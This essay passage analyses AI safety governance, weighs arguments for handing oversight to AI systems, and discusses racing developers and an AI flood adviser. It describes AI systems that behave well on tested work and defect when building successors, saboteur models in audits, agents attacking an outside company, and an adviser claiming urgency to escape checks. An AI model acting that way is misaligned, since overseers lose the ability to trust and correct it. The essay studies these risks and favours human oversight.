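A law could bind every developer in a country. Illinois already mandates audits, and the European Commission can restrict a model. But Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* noted in February that the safety laws of California and New York had no way to verify that developers follow their published plans. It argues for private audits under public supervision, on the grounds that officials probably couldn't write good technical standards.

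Federal legislation has largely stalled, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but President Trump could veto it. In the meantime, legal obstacles mean that companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination, as Amodei acknowledges in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

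International enforcement looks even less likely for now. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### The argument for deferring to AI systems

If limits are hard to enforce, people may have to rely on AI systems to do the checking. Clymer (2025), in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, argues that safety researchers should aim for a point at which they can safely hand their work over to AI agents. They would not have to solve every problem that vastly more capable systems might pose, since the agents could work on those. The argument has four premises:

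1. People can test an AI system on work they are still able to judge, and it does this work well and honestly.
2. Its conduct on this work predicts its conduct on work that people can't judge.
3. It can oversee its successors at least as well as people could.
4. Its successors remain trustworthy when they take over in turn.

The third premise compares AI overseers with real human ones, who are often tired, slow and short of time. AI overseers could make mistakes and still be an improvement, so someone who rejects them has to show that continued human oversight would be safer. The premise currently looks weak for work without a clear score, because AI systems in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment were poor at choosing what evidence to collect, though this could change quickly.

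Most of the disagreement is about premise 2. If a system completes 1,000 research tasks without misconduct, people can be 95% confident that its rate of misconduct on tasks of that kind is below about 0.3%. But people chose tasks they could check, so those tasks are not a random sample of the system's future work.

Secret checks help if the system can't tell which of its tasks people will examine, because it would then have to behave well on all of them to avoid being caught. However, a system that can recognise work too difficult for anyone to check could misbehave on that work without needing to recognise tests. It would be especially unlikely to mistake taking charge of its own successor for a routine task.

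Clymer considers a system that plans to do six-month tasks safely and then defect when it gets to build its successor. He suggests people might detect this thought. He also believes, but does not claim to have shown, that spotting faked good behavior is easier than making a system cope with situations very unlike its tests.

The experiments on planted faults give the suggestion some support, because auditors found a saboteur that had written down its goal. But those saboteurs had not been trained to hide their goals, and OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A system might also form such a goal only after the handover, in which case even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing during the tests.

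Clymer also suggests using a varied group of AI researchers that would go wrong in different ways and could correct one another. This would help with honest mistakes as well as deception, but only if their errors differed. The evidence on similar models gives some reason to doubt that they would.

The fourth premise gets harder to satisfy as handovers become more frequent, for the same reason that long chains of overseers fail. If each handover had a 99% chance of preserving trustworthiness, the chance that every handover in a year would succeed would be 77% with 26 handovers and 96% with four. A speed limit could therefore make deferral safer even if people never learned to check the systems themselves.

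A later essay from Forethought, a research group, defends handing over more than research to AI. It argues that the quality of decisions may be what matters, not whether people took part in making them, and suggests that people could stay involved in the decisions they care about most. Someone could accept both points and still refuse to defer to AI, because people who can't check its decisions don't know how good they are.

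Bodkin and colleagues would keep human oversight until there is a strong safety case for removing it. This seems the better default while premise 2 has so little direct evidence. Deferral can also happen in stages. A developer could first let an AI system oversee only work that people can check later with more effort, then extend its authority if those checks go well.

### A rival that does neither

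Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead of a rival that neither limits its work nor tests its AI systems before relying on them. If the careful developer delays each model by six weeks, the rival catches up after two models. After that, the careful developer's limit no longer slows the most capable AI. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing its own delay.

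The limit would still protect people from the careful developer's own systems. This protection has some value, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, were still being tested. The developer could also use its three months to produce safety methods, though it can't rely on the rival to adopt them.

Deferring to its AI systems might let the developer keep up, because they could do safety research as fast as they improved the models. But proper tests of premise 2 would also take time, and they would be the easiest step to shorten when the rival came close. If the developer skipped them and its systems were untrustworthy, it would become a second reckless developer.

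Neither response therefore solves the problem unless something also restrains the rival. Until then, a developer with a lead can reasonably use the extra time for testing. A developer without a lead has more reason to restrict the activities that could cause severe harm, such as giving agents internet access during tests, than to slow all its work.

### An adviser in an emergency

Delay can be dangerous when a government is handling an emergency. Suppose a storm is filling the river, the AI adviser recommends new actions every ten minutes, and checking each one takes an hour. Officials who act only on recommendations they have checked will always be using information that is at least an hour old.

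Officials can still decide which actions need a check. Suppose an unnecessary evacuation does 1 unit of harm, and failing to evacuate before a flood does 50. Following unchecked advice to evacuate is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is more than 2%. Opening a gate that deliberately floods one village might do 30 units of harm and prevent 50 downstream, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of the downstream flood would otherwise be more than 60%. Officials could sensibly follow the adviser's warnings without a check and still insist that an engineer confirm the need to open the gate.

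Tests on past floods give some reason to rely on the adviser, but the worst storm is likely to be the one least like those floods. The council can do much of the checking in advance by agreeing which gates the adviser may operate, within what limits and for how long. It also needs a way to declare an emergency without relying on the adviser. Otherwise the adviser could gain the right to act without checks by reporting that there was no time for them.
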